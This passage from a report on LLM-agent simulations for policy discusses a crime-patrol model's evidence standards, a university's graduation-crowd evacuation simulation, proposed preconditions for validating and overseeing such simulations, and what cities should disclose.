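CrimeMind has a target pattern, a theory of crime and supporting data, so it could nominally qualify for Level 3. But most of its evidence concerns the map, and none of it isolates offenders' response to patrols. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some evidence is easy to add and that the difficulty is making sure it is relevant. They also found that researchers often treat evidence that individual agents work well as support for claims about the whole society. According to their paper, 22 of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed relied mainly on whether the behaviour was believable.

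Requiring a plausible mechanism can be too strict. If a simulation had correctly forecast the effects of twenty patrol trials, a city could reasonably use it to forecast a similar twenty-first without knowing why it worked. Zhao and colleagues accept this for interventions that someone has tested or can test. The requirement can also be too lenient, because a simulation can include a plausible mechanism but get its strength wrong. Knowing that some offenders avoid the police doesn't settle whether two extra officers prevent one robbery or six.

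How much evidence a city needs should depend on how it plans to use the simulation. An exploratory simulation is enough to choose which streets to include in a trial, since the trial will reveal a mistake. Changing patrols everywhere without a trial requires both a plausible mechanism and evidence that the simulation has predicted real effects. The researchers should state the simulation's purpose before they see the results. Zhao and colleagues cite the philosopher Eckhart Arnold's complaint that modellers often call their work "merely heuristic" only after somebody has criticised it.

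### The campus that rehearsed its graduation

The emergency planners mentioned at the start of this report belonged to a university team that worked with researchers from May 2024 to August 2025. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* describes how they came to use a simulation they had at first distrusted. Before the project, the team planned for emergencies by discussing a map. One member complained that this treated everyone as a "blank human" who behaved like everybody else.

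The first version had 100 agents playing students who received a lockdown announcement and passed messages to one another. The planners cared about misinformation, but they doubted that anyone could check the result. In a real emergency, students might talk in private Discord channels, and people abroad might spread rumours that the university never saw. So the team switched to simulating the graduation ceremony, which happens every year and could be watched by the researchers.

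The second version put 500 students in a simplified stadium. The planners immediately saw that it lacked aisles and bottlenecks, wheelchair users, volunteer coordinators, a realistic number of people and the wording of the official announcement. None of the planners had mentioned accessibility before they saw every agent move at the same speed.

The third version, which had 3,000 agents and most of these features, changed how the planners used the simulation. They noticed that crowds collided well before reaching the exits because students were heading for distant ones. This helped them think about where to place volunteers, and they used recordings of the simulation to train coordinators before the May 2025 ceremony.

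At the ceremony, the researchers found that more than half of those attending were family and friends, and that students looking for them caused the worst congestion. The training recordings had shown only students and coordinators. The planners had begun to rely on the simulation before anyone had compared it with a real crowd.

The final version of the simulation had about 13,000 agents, including families. GPT-4.1 generated their intended destinations and what they said to each other, while written rules controlled their movement through the stadium. A simulated routine exit took about 20 minutes, as it did in reality. One planner said this gave the team "some baseline trust", and the team then asked about storms and bomb threats.

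They measured how long it took 80% of the agents to leave. Moving the coordinators, one of the planners' first ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23% in a simulated storm. A planner then suggested another exit behind the stage, but it was less effective in the simulation. The team adopted new guidance for coordinators and separate procedures for different emergencies, and began reviewing whether the northwest exit was feasible.

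The planners started with a scene they could check, so they could correct the simulation before relying on it for a rare event. But the researchers had rebuilt the simulation after watching the same ceremony, so its final match with the ceremony wasn't an independent test. Planners also can't infer much about behavior during a bomb threat from how people calmly leave a ceremony. The researchers didn't measure whether the new procedures made anyone safer, or test whether an ordinary rule-based evacuation model would have found the same exit.

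The researchers expect such simulations to work best where planners can observe a recurring baseline, control the measures they test and discuss the results in practical terms. A police department controls its patrols but can't observe how robbers make decisions. It could start by comparing the simulation with something it can observe, such as how the crowd moves along Station Road after a football match. Agreement would support only the simulated movement, and the department would still need to test deterrence separately.

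### Three preconditions and their problems

In a paper for PoliSim, a workshop on policy simulation held in Barcelona in April 2026, Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using these simulations in policy.

Researchers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Such a simulation should play a significant role in a decision only if its makers have compared it with what the communities report, worked with those communities to produce the calibration data, and disclosed which differences among people it can't capture. If they haven't, they should limit the simulation to groups for which they can validate it.

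This could exclude the people a policy affects most. A patrol simulation that left out the most heavily policed neighbourhoods would be of little use, so in practice the city would have to work with those residents or give up the simulation. Giving it up doesn't guarantee a fairer decision, because the police chief may still rely on the same biased records.

The second precondition is that the people being simulated take part in the project. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, help validate the model, and be able to challenge how its results are interpreted before it informs a recommendation. The campus project falls short of this standard because its design work mainly involved five staff members, while most of the simulated people were students and their families.

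Residents can notice mistakes that outsiders miss, but Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat any disagreement between a model and what residents report as a failure of the model. Near the greened lots in Philadelphia, residents' perception of crime fell far more than reported crime did, so a simulation could match one change and not the other. It's also unclear who should speak for a street where shopkeepers want more patrols and teenagers want fewer.

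The third precondition is accountability. The public record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. Luo and colleagues argue that without such a record, a court may find no identifiable decision to review, because the developer, the city and the consultant can each blame another. The validators should be independent of whoever paid for the simulation, and people affected by the city's decision should have a formal way to contest it.

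There is reason to validate a simulation's results independently, even though a city doesn't demand this for a police chief's hunch. A number in an official report can stay in use longer than a hunch, and later models may take it as their baseline. A stronger objection to independent validation is that openness can help people who intend harm. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a crowded event could help an attacker cause the most harm. A city could give independent reviewers the full program and publish the methods without the exact patrol times.

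### What a report to the city should disclose

- Who commissioned, built and validated the simulation, and whether residents had a say in it.
- Which decision it should inform, and whether its makers called it exploratory before they saw the results.
- The exact language model, prompts and settings, and how the program handled failed calls.
- The estimated effect for every model, wording and set of seeds tried, including those that disagree.
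- How much the simulated offenders differed from one another, and how often they offended with no police nearby.
- Where the crime records came from, and where officers were patrolling at the time.
- Whether the prompt included race, and what happened when only race changed.
- Results of the negative controls, the audit of stated reasons and any comparison with field trials.
- Which people and conditions the simulation leaves out, and how residents can challenge its use.
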